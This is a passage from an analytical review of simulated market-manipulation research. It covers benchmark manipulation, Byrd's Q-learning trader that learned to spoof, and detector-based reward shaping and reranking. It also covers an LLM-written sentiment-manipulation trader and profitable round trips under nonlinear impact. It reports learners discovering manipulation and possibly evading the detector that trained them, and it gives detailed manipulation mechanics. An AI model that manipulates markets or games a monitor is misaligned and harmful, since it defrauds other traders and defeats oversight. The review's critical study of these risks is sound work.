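- their combined total surplus, including the contracts, rises

An invented example shows how the last two results, which look contradictory, fit together. A seller values a unit at 99,500, an honest buyer values it at 101,000, and the manipulator values it at 100,000. In an honest market, the buyer pays 100,200, but in the manipulated market, the manipulator buys the unit for 101,700. If the session has 20 trades and the other 19 do not change, the benchmark rises by 1,500 / 20 = 75, which is worth 3,000 on 40 contracts.

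| | Honest market | Manipulated market | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | 700 | 2,200 | +1,500 |
| Honest buyer | 800 | 0 | −800 |
| Manipulator, from trading | 0 | −1,700 | −1,700 |
| **Market surplus** | **1,500** | **500** | **−1,000** |
| Manipulator, from contracts | 0 | 3,000 | +3,000 |
| **Total surplus of the traders** | **1,500** | **3,500** | **+2,000** |
| Other side of the contracts | 0 | −3,000 | −3,000 |
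| **Everyone** | **1,500** | **500** | **−1,000** |

The price cancels out of the traders' total market surplus because whatever one trader pays, another receives. The final underlying value also cancels out, since every long position has a matching short one. The total therefore depends only on the traders' private values, and it falls when the manipulator's high bids take units away from traders who value them more. In the example, the unit goes to a trader who values it 1,000 less than the honest buyer does, so total surplus falls by 1,000.

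The traders' total surplus rises because it includes the manipulator's contracts but excludes the people on the other side of them, who pay for both the manipulator's profit and the background traders' gains. When those people are included, the group is worse off.

Shearer and colleagues give a similar explanation using a contract with one counterparty, but they describe both the contract and the market as zero-sum. The market cannot be zero-sum, because it would then have no surplus to lose. Traders in this simulation create surplus by moving units to whoever values them most.

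The researchers conclude that background traders have no incentive to help stop the manipulation or to avoid trading with the manipulator. This is true of them as a group, but individual traders can still lose. The honest buyer in the example misses a purchase worth 800 and may never find out why.

The size of the contracts helps explain these results. A rough calculation from the private values suggests that about ten trades would be enough to move every unit to the trader who values it most, for a total gain of around 7,000 across all eleven traders. Random pricing would make the actual number of trades higher. A manipulator with 40 contracts would gain the same amount by moving the benchmark by 175, or less than 0.2%.

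The experiment does not include the people on the other side of the contracts or others who rely on the benchmark. Shearer and colleagues point out that a distorted benchmark is less useful for hedging and can cause other assets to be mispriced. With a distorted LIBOR, for example, banks might lend at rates that did not reflect their customers' risk. The organisation that runs a benchmark may have little reason to prevent distortion, because users find it hard to switch away from a widely used benchmark. LIBOR also earned no direct revenue for the banks that supplied its figures.

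### From a fixed rule to a learned strategy

The hand-built manipulator applies the same offset throughout the session, regardless of how many trades have taken place or how much time remains. It chooses at random whether to buy or sell. Shearer and colleagues acknowledged that this was probably not the most effective strategy and suggested a manipulator that responds to the state of the market.

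A table of Q-values would be impractical for such a trader. Even if the state consisted only of the trader's position, from −10 to 10, and the best bid and ask, each between 95,000 and 105,000, the table would need more than a billion rows. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which estimates the value of an action in a new situation from experience of similar ones.

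Some methods also train a network to choose the action. In Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), one network outputs an action, such as a price, and another estimates how much reward will follow. The action can be any number in a range instead of one of five offsets. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) uses TD3, a refinement of DDPG that makes training more stable.

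A program trained on the manipulator's total surplus faces a delayed reward. With one-unit trades, the contract payoff can be written as

$$\psi\beta_T = \frac{\psi}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the price of trade $i$. If there are 25 trades, paying one unit more on any of them costs 1 immediately and brings in 40 / 25 = 1.60 after the market closes. The program has to connect the later gain to the earlier overpayment, even though it does not know in advance how many trades there will be.

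Discounting would weaken that connection. If the program multiplied later rewards by 0.95 for each order it still had to place, the 1.60 would be worth more than 1 only if the trade was among roughly the last nine orders. Early in the session, the same contracts would give it no reason to overpay. Setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1 would remove this difference.

Shearer and Rauterberg compared zero-intelligence manipulators with strategies generated by deep reinforcement learning, again using zero-intelligence background traders. They report the same pattern of gains and losses as in 2019: the manipulator earns less from trading and significantly more from the benchmark. The traders' market surplus falls but their total surplus rises, at the expense of anyone with the opposite interest in the benchmark.

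The manipulator's trading loss suggests that it is responding to the benchmark-linked payoff, which rewards it for giving up trading profit when its contracts gain more. If it had simply become a better trader than its opponents, it would earn more in the market. The learned strategies are also stronger evidence than the hand-built one that a program can discover manipulation, because the hand-built rule already includes the instruction to raise prices when $\psi$ is positive.

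The benchmark manipulator needs only somebody willing to accept its bad prices, whereas Mizuta's pump-and-dump trader needs trend followers. After trading at those prices, the manipulator can keep the units until the end.

### A trader with no contracts

In their 2019 study, Shearer and colleagues kept the 40 contracts in place and compared a trader that manipulates with one that does not. They did not report the obvious control, which would be to run the same trader with no external holding.

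Testing the hand-built manipulator with $\psi = 0$ would add little, because the sign $s(\psi)$ would be zero, the offset would disappear, and all five strategies would become the same ordinary zero-intelligence strategy. The zero-offset option already shows how that strategy behaves.

The control would be much more informative for a learned strategy. A program might trade at strange prices because its training was incomplete, or because it had found a way unrelated to the benchmark to profit from zero-intelligence traders. Training the program again without contracts would show how much of its behaviour depends on them. Zhang proposes the same comparison as a test for manipulation, and it is easier to carry out on a program than on a person.

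Comparing a program trained with 40 contracts to one trained with −40 would be a partial substitute. If both bought at high prices, the contracts would be a poor explanation for the buying, but if one pushed prices up and the other pushed them down, the contracts would almost certainly be the cause.

### One manipulator, simple opponents and a fixed holding

The finding that outsiders pay for the manipulation depends on there being only one manipulator. Suppose there are two, with 40 contracts each, one wanting a higher benchmark and the other a lower one. Either can move it by making five trades at 1,500 away from 100,000, as in the earlier example with 20 other trades. If they trade only with honest traders, the payoffs to the first manipulator are:

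| | Second pushes down | Second trades honestly |
|---|---|---|
| **First pushes up** | −7,500 | +4,500 |
| **First trades honestly** | −12,000 | 0 |

Each of the two traders does better by manipulating, whatever the other does. Both therefore manipulate, the benchmark stays at 100,000, and each loses 7,500. The honest traders collect what these two lose, and outsiders with contracts lose nothing. The result is even worse in Zhang's own model, where manipulation can leave every trader worse off.

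The simplicity of the background traders matters less here than it would for spoofing, because benchmark manipulation does not require misleading anyone. Their simplicity still affects how much the manipulation costs. Heuristic belief learners might take the manipulator's high bids as a sign that the security is worth more and raise their own, which would move the benchmark at no further cost to the manipulator. More sophisticated traders might realise that the bids contain no information and trade more with one another at ordinary prices, which would reduce the weight of the manipulator's purchases in the average. Zero-intelligence traders can respond only by changing their acceptance thresholds, so the experiment does not show which effect would be larger.

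Fixing the holding in advance probably favours the manipulator most, because it starts with 40 contracts and pays nothing for them. A seller who expected it to raise the benchmark by 300 would charge 300 more for each contract. The extra 12,000 would cancel the gain from manipulation, and the manipulator would still lose 7,500 on its trades. Once it had bought the contracts, it would be better off manipulating, because otherwise it would lose the whole 12,000, but it would have done better not to buy them at all. The experiment therefore fits a trader that already holds contracts for another reason, such as hedging, better than one that buys them to manipulate.

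Shearer and colleagues also tested only one size of holding in each direction, so they did not find the size below which manipulation stops being profitable. With a holding of 10 instead of 40, the five purchases in the earlier example would gain 3,000 and still cost 7,500.

Other contracts do not pay in proportion to the benchmark. Some cryptocurrency lending systems automatically sell a borrower's collateral once a published price falls below a threshold, and the person who carries out the sale can profit from it. A tiny push to the price can then be worth a great deal, but only if the price is already just above the threshold. A fixed offset would waste money on most of its trades, while a program that learned from the state of the market could wait until the price was close.

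Later experiments have studied learned manipulation in other settings instead of varying these assumptions. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* studies influence over other traders' beliefs. Tsaknaki and colleagues train a DDPG trader that has no outside contracts and must profit from price impact alone.

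## A trader rewarded only for realised profit, and a detector added to its reward

Unlike the benchmark manipulator, which recovers its trading losses from its contracts, Byrd's trader has no contracts and is rewarded only for realised profit. The trader, a Q-learning program, learned to spoof in a simulated market where some traders read the order book. Byrd then added a spoofing detector to the reward. The resulting trader scored low on the detector and still made good profits, but the other traders' losses suggest that some manipulation remained.

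### A market with ten order-book readers

The experiments run in ABIDES, an open-source market simulator. The background traders are:

- 500 zero-intelligence traders, similar to those in the benchmark experiment
- 500 value traders, who buy when the market price is below their valuation and sell when it is above
- 10 order-book traders, who predict short-term price moves from the volume waiting on each side of the book

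Only the ten order-book traders react directly to a false order. *Multi-Agent Market Simulation for Deep Reinforcement Learning with High-Frequency Historical Order Streams* (Byrd, 2025) describes such a trader in a later simulator. The trader compares the volume on the two sides of the order book and bets that the price will move towards the side with less volume, so a large false bid gives it a reason to buy.

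The experimental trader is also much faster than the order-book traders. Its messages reach the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, while theirs take between 21 and 399 microseconds. It can therefore withdraw a false bid very quickly when the market moves.

Before training anything, Byrd ran a hand-coded spoofer and an honest version of it for 1,160 simulated days. Spoofing was profitable at every setting. Larger false orders hurt the order-book traders more, up to a limit, while the other two groups gained. Byrd presumes that the order-book traders had been exploiting those groups and no longer could.

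Later results from the same market suggest a different explanation. Even when the experimental trader is honest, nine of the ten order-book traders lose an average of 1,654 dollars a day, while each zero-intelligence trader gains 55, so the order-book traders as a group were not exploiting others very successfully. When false bids lead them to overpay, they overpay whoever sells to them, and most of the possible sellers are zero-intelligence and value traders.

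### Seven conditions and six actions

The learning program observes its situation as a set of yes-or-no conditions:

- It holds shares.
- It bought those shares at a good price.
- It could buy now for less than a reasonable price.
- Selling now would beat its profit target.
- Selling now would exceed its maximum permitted loss.
- It has unfilled orders.
- The market has moved since it placed them.

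Seven such conditions give at most 128 states, so with six actions the Q-table needs only 768 values. None of the conditions describes the volume waiting in the order book, so the program never observes the imbalance it creates.

| Action | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Aggressive entry | Buys a set quantity at whatever price is available |
| Passive entry | Posts a limit order to buy slightly below the current price |
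| Exit | Sells all the shares it holds |
| Cancel | Withdraws all its unfilled orders |
| Update passive entry | Cancels its passive order and posts a new one near the current price |
| Do nothing | Waits |

The reward is the gain or loss in dollars when the program closes a position, minus a small charge for every request it sends to the exchange. The program must buy before it sells and can hold only a set number of shares, so it cannot raise its profit just by taking a bigger position.

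No single action here is manipulative, but a trader can combine them to spoof. Byrd checked this with two fixed rules. The honest rule buys when the price is good and sells when it reaches the profit target. The spoofing rule adds false bids, following the hand-coded spoofer's routine. Over 100 simulated days, the honest rule averaged a profit of 517 dollars a day and the spoofing rule averaged 48,627 dollars.

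### Learning with three actions and with six

Byrd first trained a restricted learner that could only buy aggressively, exit or do nothing. It trained for ten simulated days and then traded for another ten, and Byrd repeated this ten times. The program explored using the Boltzmann method, which chooses each action with probability

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_j e^{Q(s,j)}}$$

so that actions with higher estimated values are more likely but the others still get a chance. The restricted learner earned 405 dollars a day on average. It lost money on only 5% of days, and its average loss on those days was 195 dollars. Its detector score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was practically zero.

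With all six actions, the program earned far more. Its profit depended on the size of the passive order, which Byrd set in advance:

| Shares in the passive order | Learner's average daily profit | Average daily loss of the nine slower order-book traders |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 23,644 | 118,565 |
| 1,000 | 100,450 | 293,520 |
| 1,250 | 119,480 | 499,619 |
| 1,500 | 120,997 | 546,697 |
| 2,000 | 96,195 | 614,292 |
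| 2,500 | 61,764 | 756,587 |

The learner's detector score averaged 0.755 across all sizes, compared with 0.842 for the fixed spoofing rule. At four of the six sizes, the learner also earned more than the original hand-coded spoofer, which made $88,985 a day.

Q-learning can reach this strategy without any information about demand. Suppose the learner holds shares and the price is still below its profit target. The restricted learner can only wait or sell too early. If the unrestricted learner posts a large bid, the order-book traders start buying, and the price reaches the target more often. Selling at the target earns a large reward, and repeated updates credit part of that reward to the bid.

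At order sizes above 1,500 shares, the learner's profit falls even though its victims lose more. The unrestricted learner occasionally suffers very large losses, which Byrd suspects occur when other traders fill its false orders. Larger orders would leave it with more unwanted shares, which may explain the fall in profit.

Most of the money the order-book traders lose goes to traders other than the learner. The simulator's results are averages per trader, and gains and losses across the whole market add up to roughly zero. With 1,500-share orders, the ten order-book traders together lose about $5 million a day. The learner gets about 2.4% of that, and the zero-intelligence and value traders get nearly all the rest. As in Cartea and colleagues' model, the large profits depend on the victims never adapting.

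### Restricting the actions

Removing actions is the most reliable remedy in the experiment because it does not depend on recognising a spoof. The restricted learner cannot post limit orders that wait to be filled, so it cannot create false demand. It also cannot use such orders honestly, for example to buy at a better price.

In his 2025 summary of the experiment, Byrd attributes the spoofing to the learner's permission to cancel orders. The comparison does not isolate the effect of that permission, because the restricted learner also lacked both kinds of passive entry. A learner that could post bids but not cancel them might still mislead others, though it would run a greater risk of having to buy the shares. Byrd's honest rule does not post passive orders either, so the experiment does not show how much an honest trader could earn with them.

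A narrower restriction would block passive entries only while the program holds shares, which might preserve some honest uses. The fixed spoofing rule posts bids only when it already holds shares, and the program has little honest reason to bid for more then because it may hold only a set quantity. The firm would also have to withdraw any waiting bids after each purchase, since the program could otherwise post a bid first and then buy aggressively. Byrd did not test this restriction. It would suit a trader that alternates between buying and selling, but not a market maker, which normally has to keep bidding while it holds shares.

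### How Byrd trained the detector

Public market data are anonymous, so a researcher usually cannot link one trader's orders into a sequence, but the simulator records who sent each message. Byrd divided each trader's daily record into separate runs of twenty actions and labelled the runs that came from the hand-coded spoofer. This produced about 2.6 million examples, of which 84,666, or 3.2%, were spoofing.

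Each action had four features: whether it was an order or a cancellation, whether it was on the buy or sell side, its price relative to the best bid or ask, and its quantity. Byrd compared six neural-network designs and tried different combinations of features. The final detector uses only the first two features and is a convolutional network, which looks for patterns across neighbouring actions. Byrd set aside a fifth of the examples for testing. On these, this type of network missed one of about 17,000 spoofing runs and wrongly flagged 36 of about 505,000 others.

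Price and quantity did not improve accuracy in this test, so it was reasonable to leave them out. But without them, the detector receives only four kinds of message: buy order, sell order, cancelled buy and cancelled sell. It cannot distinguish a market order that buys 100 shares immediately from a false bid for 2,500. In a separate test with another network design, Byrd found that knowing whether each message was an order or a cancellation was almost enough to detect spoofing. A detector given only that information missed 18 spoofing runs and wrongly flagged 556 others.

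Byrd labelled every run of twenty actions by the hand-coded spoofer as spoofing, whatever the actions were. The accuracy figures therefore measure only how well the network distinguished that program's messages from those of the other simulated traders. It did this almost perfectly, but a learning program could mislead people with a different pattern that the network might miss. In real markets, honest traders who cancel often could cause more false alarms.

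### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Researchers originally used reward shaping to speed up learning without changing its goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the kind of extra reward that is safe for this purpose. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the extra reward

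$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the potentials in between cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential is the same whatever the program does. If the final potential is zero, the extra rewards change every policy's total by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

This property makes potential-based shaping useless against spoofing. Suppose a designer sets the potential at −1,000 whenever recent messages resemble spoofing and at zero otherwise. Ignoring discounting, the program loses 1,000 when it starts to spoof and gets 1,000 back when it stops. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) state the condition that, without discounting, the extra rewards around any loop of states must add up to zero. A manipulator that starts and ends with no shares and no open orders can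 complete such a loop and keep its whole trading profit.

According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best, and this effect caused some well-known failures of shaping. Byrd wants this change because the most profitable policy that the program found in his market is spoofing, so the shaping has to make a less profitable policy score higher.

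### Multiplying the profit by one minus the score

When the learner closes a profitable position, Byrd reduces its reward according to the detector's score for its last twenty actions:

$$r' = r \times \left[1 - \Theta(a_0{:}a_{19})\right]$$

Here $r$ is the original reward and $\Theta$ is the score. A profit of 1,000 dollars counts in full at a score of 0, as 100 dollars at 0.9, and as nothing at 1. The formula applies only to profits. If it applied to losses too, a trader could reduce the penalty for a losing trade by resembling a spoofer.

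The reward for a profitable trade never falls below zero, so the penalty deters spoofing only if the score is high enough to offset the extra profit. With 2,500-share orders, the unrestricted learner made about 150 times as much as the restricted one. If a single spoofed trade were also 150 times as profitable as an honest one, the score would have to exceed 1 − 1/150, or about 0.993, for the honest trade to earn the higher reward. At a score of 0.9, the spoofed trade would still earn 15 times as much. A detector that gives the original pattern a very high score might therefore discourage it, but fail to discourage a variation that scores only fairly high.

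An alternative is to add or subtract a separate term. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026), which concerns programs that protect computer networks, tests a reward of the form

$$r_t = \tilde r_t + \lambda\, r_t^{\text{align}}$$

where $\tilde r_t$ is the ordinary reward, $r_t^{\text{align}}$ is a bonus for desired behaviour, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A trading firm could similarly subtract $\lambda\Theta$ from the profit. This penalty could make a spoofed trade worth less than doing nothing, but only if $\lambda$ were larger than the profit divided by the score. Multiplication avoids the need to choose a dollar amount, because the penalty grows with the profit.

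In both versions, the detector uses the last twenty actions, but the program's state contains only the seven conditions. The same sale in the same state might earn its full profit on one occasion and almost nothing on another, depending on earlier messages that the state does not record. Q-learning can only average the two rewards, so some of the penalty for spoofing may fall on honest trades.

### Reranking the actions

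Byrd's other remedy leaves the reward alone and changes how the program chooses. Before each choice, the program adds each possible action to its recent history and gets a detector score for the result. It then uses the score to reduce the action's estimated value:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)\,[1-\Theta(a,\,a_0:a_{18})]}}{\sum_j e^{Q(s,j)\,[1-\Theta(j,\,a_0:a_{18})]}}$$

An invented example with three actions shows the effect:

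| Action | Estimated value | Detector score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive entry | 5 | 0.9 | 86.7% | 6.7% |
| Exit | 3 | 0 | 11.7% | 82.1% |
| Do nothing | 1 | 0 | 1.6% | 11.1% |

Byrd takes this method from research on text-based games. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021) used a language-model classifier to steer programs towards socially acceptable actions in three such games, where acceptable behaviour could conflict with the assigned task. The classifier reduced the need for people to demonstrate good behaviour or give feedback during training.

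Reranking can respond to the history that the program's state leaves out, which may partly explain why it produced a lower detector score than reward shaping. But the formula never forbids an action. At a score of 1, the exponent is zero and the action has a weight of 1, so it is as likely as an honest action with an estimated value of zero. If the flagged action's value is negative, the formula makes it more likely. An action valued at −2 has a weight of 0.14 without the detector and 1 with a score of 1. Subtracting a penalty from the estimated value instead would avoid this.

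Reward shaping could still discourage spoofing if a firm switched the detector off after training, because it lowers the estimated value of spoofing in the Q-table. Under reranking, the table still records the full profit from any spoof that the program tries, so the firm would probably have to keep the detector running during live trading.

### Results with the detector

Byrd compares the guided learners with the earlier traders. All the amounts below are average dollars per day.

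| Experimental trader | Detector score | Its own profit | Nine slower order-book traders, average | Fastest order-book trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rule | 0.000 | 517 | −1,654 | 1,985 |
| Restricted learner | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 | 2,123 |
| Spoofing rule | 0.842 | 48,627 | −158,853 | −14,827 |
| Unrestricted learner, 2,500-share orders | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 | −214,718 |
| Learner with reward shaping | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 | −10,882 |
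| Learner with reranking | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 | −12,070 |

Both remedies reduced the detector score at least tenfold and eliminated the unrestricted learner's rare, very large losses. The guided learners earned about forty times as much as the honest rule. Byrd concludes that they made high profits without learning to spoof.

How much profit the guided learners appear to give up depends on which unrestricted learner they are compared with. The table uses the one with 2,500-share orders, which made about half as much as the one with 1,500-share orders. The guided learners earn roughly a third of the first learner's profit but 17% to 18% of the second's. The score of 0.755 is an average over all order sizes, although the profit beside it is for one size.

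A limit on order size might have achieved much of the same improvement. With 750-share orders and no detector, the unrestricted learner earned 23,644 dollars, slightly more than either guided learner. The nine slower order-book traders lost an average of 118,565 dollars, compared with about 85,000 under guidance. The detector therefore reduced their losses by less than 30% relative to 750-share orders, compared with nearly 90% relative to 2,500-share orders. The comparison omits the guided learners' order size, so it is unclear how much the detector would add to a strict size limit.

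### Losses that the detector does not explain

The order-book traders' losses are the strongest reason to doubt that guidance removed the manipulation. With the guided learners, the nine slower traders lose about fifty times as much as under the honest rule, and more than half as much as under the fixed spoofing rule, whose detector score is more than ten times higher. The fastest order-book trader goes from a gain of about 2,000 dollars to a loss of more than 10,000. Byrd does not demonstrate it, but one can reasonably infer that the guided learners still exploit these traders in ways the detector does not flag.

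Occasional spoofing of the original kind could explain some of the losses. The reranking learner's score is about 6% of the unrestricted learner's. If it spoofed 6% as often, with the same results as the 2,500-share learner, it would make about 3,500 dollars from spoofing and cost each slower order-book trader about 43,000. It made 21,871 dollars and cost them 83,964. For reward shaping, the same calculation gives a profit of 5,900 dollars and a loss of 72,000 per slower trader, while the actual figures were 19,987 and 86,130. Occasional spoofing could therefore account for most of the victims' losses under reward shaping, but for less than a third of the learner's profit under either remedy. This is only a rough check, because the average score doesn't measure how many times the learner spoofed, and a few spoofs might be unusually profitable.

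The learners may also have found a different way to mislead. The detector depends on the sequence of purchases, sales and cancellations, not their size. A program could post a large bid, leave it in the book while it sold its shares, and cancel less often than the original spoofer. The order-book traders would still respond to the extra volume, but the sequence might look more like honest trading. The charge for each request would also give the program a small reason to cancel less.

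The order-book traders' losses do not prove manipulation, because honest limit orders could cause losses too. These traders react to waiting volume whether or not it is genuine, so a patient buyer who wanted every share would also unbalance the order book and could lead them to overpay. But a profit forty times that of the honest rule still needs an explanation. The experiment has no honest trader that uses limit orders, so it cannot show whether such a profit is possible without misleading anyone.

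Byrd acknowledges that the study treats a high detector score as equivalent to spoofing, and that guidance can inhibit only what the detector recognises. The study therefore uses the same detector to train the learner and to evaluate it. A low score could mean that the learner has stopped manipulating or that it has found a form of manipulation the detector misses, just as manipulators can learn to evade surveillance.

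A better test would use another detector that played no part in the training and takes price and quantity into account. Researchers could also check whether prices rise after a guided learner posts a bid and fall back after it sells. They could estimate the honest profit from limit orders by training a learner whose waiting bids could never exceed the number of shares it was allowed to hold. Byrd recommends combining several detectors, which would help if they relied on different evidence.

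### Deep learning and several traders

In a student project supervised by Byrd, Warlick replaced the Q-table with a deep Q-network, a neural network that can use continuous information, such as prices, instead of yes-or-no conditions. Warlick reports in *From Single to Multi-Agent AI Traders*, a 2024 summary of the project, that the network also learned to spoof when it could place and cancel limit orders. But it often found profitable strategies that did not involve spoofing, perhaps because it had more information about how the simulated traders behaved. The summary does not include the frequency of either outcome, so it supports Byrd's finding that spoofing can emerge but does not show how likely it is.

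Warlick also trained a detector based on transformers, the type of network behind large language models. It reached 99.9% accuracy, about the same as an earlier design. If spoofing was as rare in Warlick's data as in Byrd's, a detector that never flagged anything would be about 97% accurate.

Spoofing is harder to detect when several traders belong to the same firm. One could buy and sell the shares while another posted and cancelled the false bids, and neither sequence of messages would look like a complete spoof. Warlick found that several deep Q-networks that shared information about upcoming trades could remain profitable while making detection much harder. An exchange that did not know which connections belonged together would have to test combinations of them, and twenty connections have more than a million. A firm supervising its own programs would have an easier task because it could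 merge all their messages into one sequence before scoring it.

Whether spoofing is profitable also depends on the market's liquidity, or how easily people can trade. In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a deep-learning spoofer in a market with 24 background traders and a market maker. The spoofer always posted a false bid for 200 units and learned only what price to ask for the single unit it was selling, so the experiment does not test whether a program would discover spoofing. When the market maker provided more liquidity, spoofing became much less profitable and the spoofer behaved more like an ordinary trader. In liquid conditions, the spoofer also needed frequent access to the market, because a slow spoofer could not adjust its false orders in time. Byrd's learner had an extreme speed advantage and faced no dedicated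 market maker, so its profits could be much smaller if it were slower or faced one.

Another student project, Dasgupta's *Examining Misbehavior of Artificial Intelligence Traders in Simulated Financial Markets*, studied front-running, in which a broker trades ahead of clients whose orders it knows about. Dasgupta trained one deep-learning trader with access to a broker's list of waiting client orders and, as a control, another without it. The trader with access sometimes bought or sold just before a client did the same, which looked like front-running. But the two traders' overall results were indistinguishable, so the timing may have been a coincidence.

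Byrd later gave a learning trader a way to influence others without using the order book. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, the learning trader chooses how many shares to trade and how positive or negative a social media post should be. A language model writes the post, and another simulated trader reads it along with other posts and trades on their general mood. The learning trader's reward is the percentage change in its portfolio's value, which is a position-linked payoff.

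Across nine securities, the learner's average profit per session rose from about $533 without posts to $803 with them, and the reader's losses increased by an average of 14%. The size of the benefit is uncertain because profits varied between runs by far more than this gain, and the results come from the same periods the learner had trained on. Byrd suggests using similar guidance to control what the program posts and when. A detector for this purpose would have to judge whether a post was misleading, which would require the wording of the post as well as the trades around it.

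## A trader rewarded for round-trip profit when price impact is nonlinear

Byrd's learner made money because ten traders misread its bids. Tsaknaki and colleagues studied a market with no other traders, where an equation sets the price from the learner's own trades and random shocks. Large trades move the price only a little more than small ones, so a trader can profit by pushing the price up with many small purchases and then selling everything in a few large sales. They asked whether the learner would discover this strategy, and whether it would do better than an analyst who knew the form of the equation but had to estimate its constants.

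The learner must finish with no holdings, and the shocks average zero, so an honest trader in this market can expect no profit and would do best not to trade. The experiment can therefore test whether a program discovers manipulation, but not whether it would choose manipulation over an honest way to profit.

### Why permanent impact has to be linear

Dynamic arbitrage is a round trip with positive expected profit. In *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, Huberman and Stanzl call its extreme form quasi-arbitrage, where a trader can find round trips with ever larger expected profits that grow faster than the risk. A market that offered this could not last, because the trader would always want to trade more.

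Huberman and Stanzl (2004) prove that if impact works the same way in every period, permanent impact must be proportional to trade size to rule out manipulation. Their proof shows how to exploit any other relationship between impact and trade size. Suppose a purchase raises the price by more than an equal sale lowers it. A trader can buy $q$ shares in each of $m$ periods and sell $q$ in each of the next $m$. The gain from the asymmetry grows with $m^2$ while the other trading costs grow only with $m$, so a long enough round trip makes a profit. If purchases and sales have equal effects but impact flattens out for large trades, the trader can profit by buying in small pieces and selling in large ones.

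Temporary impact can have a more general shape, as long as buying and selling are equally costly and each trade worsens the trader's own price by at least half of its permanent effect.

Even linear impact can allow profitable manipulation if liquidity changes over time. Huberman and Stanzl give an example with a starting price of 10. In the first two periods, each share bought raises the price by 1, and in the third period trades don't move the price. A trader who buys one share at 11 and another at 12 can then sell both at 12, for a profit of 1. Buying $q$ shares each time makes a profit of $q^2$.

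### The expected cash flow

In the 2026 model, a trade of $v$ units has a permanent impact of

$$f(v) = \theta\, \mathrm{sign}(v)\, |v|^{\delta}$$

and a temporary impact of $\kappa v$. Since a round trip's trades add up to zero, the expected cash flow can be written as

$$\mathbb{E}[X_T] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f(v_t)\, q_t \;-\; \kappa \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t^2$$

where $q_t$ is the number of units held after step $t$. Each purchase raises the price at which the trader can later sell everything it holds, and the second sum is the cost of trading.

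If impact is linear, $\delta$ is 1 and $f(v_t) = \theta v_t$. At each step,

$$q_t^2 - q_{t-1}^2 = 2 v_t q_t - v_t^2$$

and over a round trip the left-hand sides add up to zero. The sum of $v_t q_t$ is therefore half the sum of $v_t^2$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[X_T] = \left(\frac{\theta}{2} - \kappa\right) \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t^2$$

Tsaknaki and colleagues set $\theta$ to 0.0001 and $\kappa$ to 0.0003, so the bracket equals −0.00025. With linear impact, every round trip would lose money, whatever the order or size of the trades.

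They set $\delta$ to 0.1 instead, which makes impact extremely concave. A trade ten times as large moves the price only 26% further.

### A profitable round trip in 21 steps

The simplest manipulation uses two trading speeds. The trader buys $\alpha$ units in each of the first $n$ steps and sells equal amounts in each of the remaining $k$. Its expected cash flow is $A\alpha^{1+\delta} - B\alpha^2$, where

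$$A = \frac{\theta n}{2}\left(n + 1 - (k-1)\,(n/k)^{\delta}\right), \qquad B = \kappa n \left(1 + \frac{n}{k}\right)$$

and the best purchase size is

$$\alpha^* = \left(\frac{(1+\delta)A}{2B}\right)^{1/(1-\delta)}$$

With 21 steps, the best choice is to buy for 18 and sell for 3. This gives $A = 0.01495$, $B = 0.0378$ and $\alpha^* = 0.184$.

| | 18 purchases | 3 sales |
|---|---|---|
| Units per step | 0.184 | 1.101 |
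| Total units | 3.304 | 3.304 |
| Total permanent change in price | +0.00152 | −0.00030 |
| Average trade price, compared with the starting price | +0.00077 | +0.00109 |

The trader sells for about 0.000315 more per unit than it paid, so its expected profit is 3.304 × 0.000315, or 0.00104. With linear impact, the same trades would lose 0.00106.

The profit depends heavily on $\delta$. With square-root impact ($\delta = 0.5$) and the other constants unchanged, the best two-speed round trip would earn only about 0.00006. Even at the lowest volatility in the study, 1,000 tests would be too few to reliably distinguish this profit from zero.

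A trader that can trade a different amount at each step can earn more, but the problem then has many local optima, which are strategies that no small change improves. Tsaknaki and colleagues ran a standard numerical optimiser from 500 random starting points. In tests, the best strategy it found earned nearly twice as much as the two-speed strategy.

The constants come partly from *Direct Estimation of Equity Market Impact* (Almgren, Thum and colleagues, 2005), which analysed orders from Citigroup's US share-trading desks. Tsaknaki and colleagues match that study's ratios of volatility to $\theta$ and $\kappa$. Their text gives these ratios as 56 and 167, but the constants they list produce roughly the reverse. The order matters because even linear impact would allow a profitable round trip if $\theta$ were 0.0003 and $\kappa$ 0.0001. The spread of the test results matches the listed constants,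 so the error is probably only in the text.

The assumed shape of impact is a bigger concern. The 2026 model has linear temporary impact and highly concave permanent impact. Almgren and colleagues found that temporary impact grows with the 3/5 power of the trading rate, and *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear* (Guéant, 2013) reports that they also fitted a nearly linear permanent impact. Tsaknaki and colleagues cite other studies in which the impact of individual trades is concave, but the Almgren study, which supplied their ratios, is poor support for a permanent-impact exponent of 0.1.

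### Learning from 500 episodes

The learner uses DDPG, with one network (the actor) to choose trades and another (the critic) to estimate their reward. The actor receives three numbers: the current holdings, the step and the price. It can buy or sell up to 15 units. Training repeats these steps:

1. The actor chooses a trade, and the program adds random noise so that it tries alternatives. The noise shrinks as training continues.
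2. The program stores the state, the trade, the reward and the next state in a memory.
3. It draws 128 past steps at random and adjusts the critic's estimates towards the target $r_t + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$, where $\pi(s')$ is the actor's choice in the next state.
4. It adjusts the actor slightly to make choices that the critic rates more highly.

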